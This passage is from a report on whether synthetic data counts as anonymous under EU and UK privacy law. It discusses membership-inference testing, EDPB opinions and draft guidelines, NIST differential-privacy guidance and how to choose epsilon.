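Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk to attacks. For example, they use membership inference for linkability. They acknowledge the match is incomplete. Membership inference connects a person to the training data, but it doesn't test whether someone could link synthetic records to an outside database.

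It is difficult for the data holder to judge what counts as inference. Read literally, the term could include the insurer's conclusion about a client's liver scarring, even if the client's record was never in the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro count only the extra information an attacker gains because a person's record was used. That matches the definition of a leak used here, but it is their interpretation of the rule.

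According to the same paper, Opinion 28/2024 on AI models from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, says that assessments should "consider direct access to the model" and include attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The opinion doesn't specify which attacks to run or what other information the attacker should have. An expert group of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority says that similarity checks on their own are "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns".

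The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy (SP 800-226), but data holders still have to choose $\varepsilon$ and decide whether the guarantee protects a single record or everything about a person. There is no agreed limit for $\varepsilon$, and no agreed rate of attack success below which data count as anonymous. Real deployments tend to use an $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 20, and at 20 the odds of an outcome can change by a factor of about 485 million. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that properly applied differential privacy can make synthetic data anonymous in the legal sense, but a publisher who relies on that conclusion has to defend the chosen $\varepsilon$.

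The legal position is still changing. In April 2026 a European research project on synthetic health data titled an interview about the law *Navigating the Grey Zone*. In May 2026 Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, warned in comments on a plan to anonymize search engine data that the same measures might not be "sufficient to achieve anonymisation" in other circumstances. A publisher therefore can't assume that a method regulators accepted elsewhere will be enough for its own data.

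The newest official text is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, explains that under the draft the same data may be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. A hospital that gives synthetic records to one research partner may therefore face an easier test than one that publishes them online. But restricting who receives the data doesn't remove every outside source of information. With genetic data, a recipient might still identify a patient by using relatives' genetic information, even if those relatives never receive the dataset.
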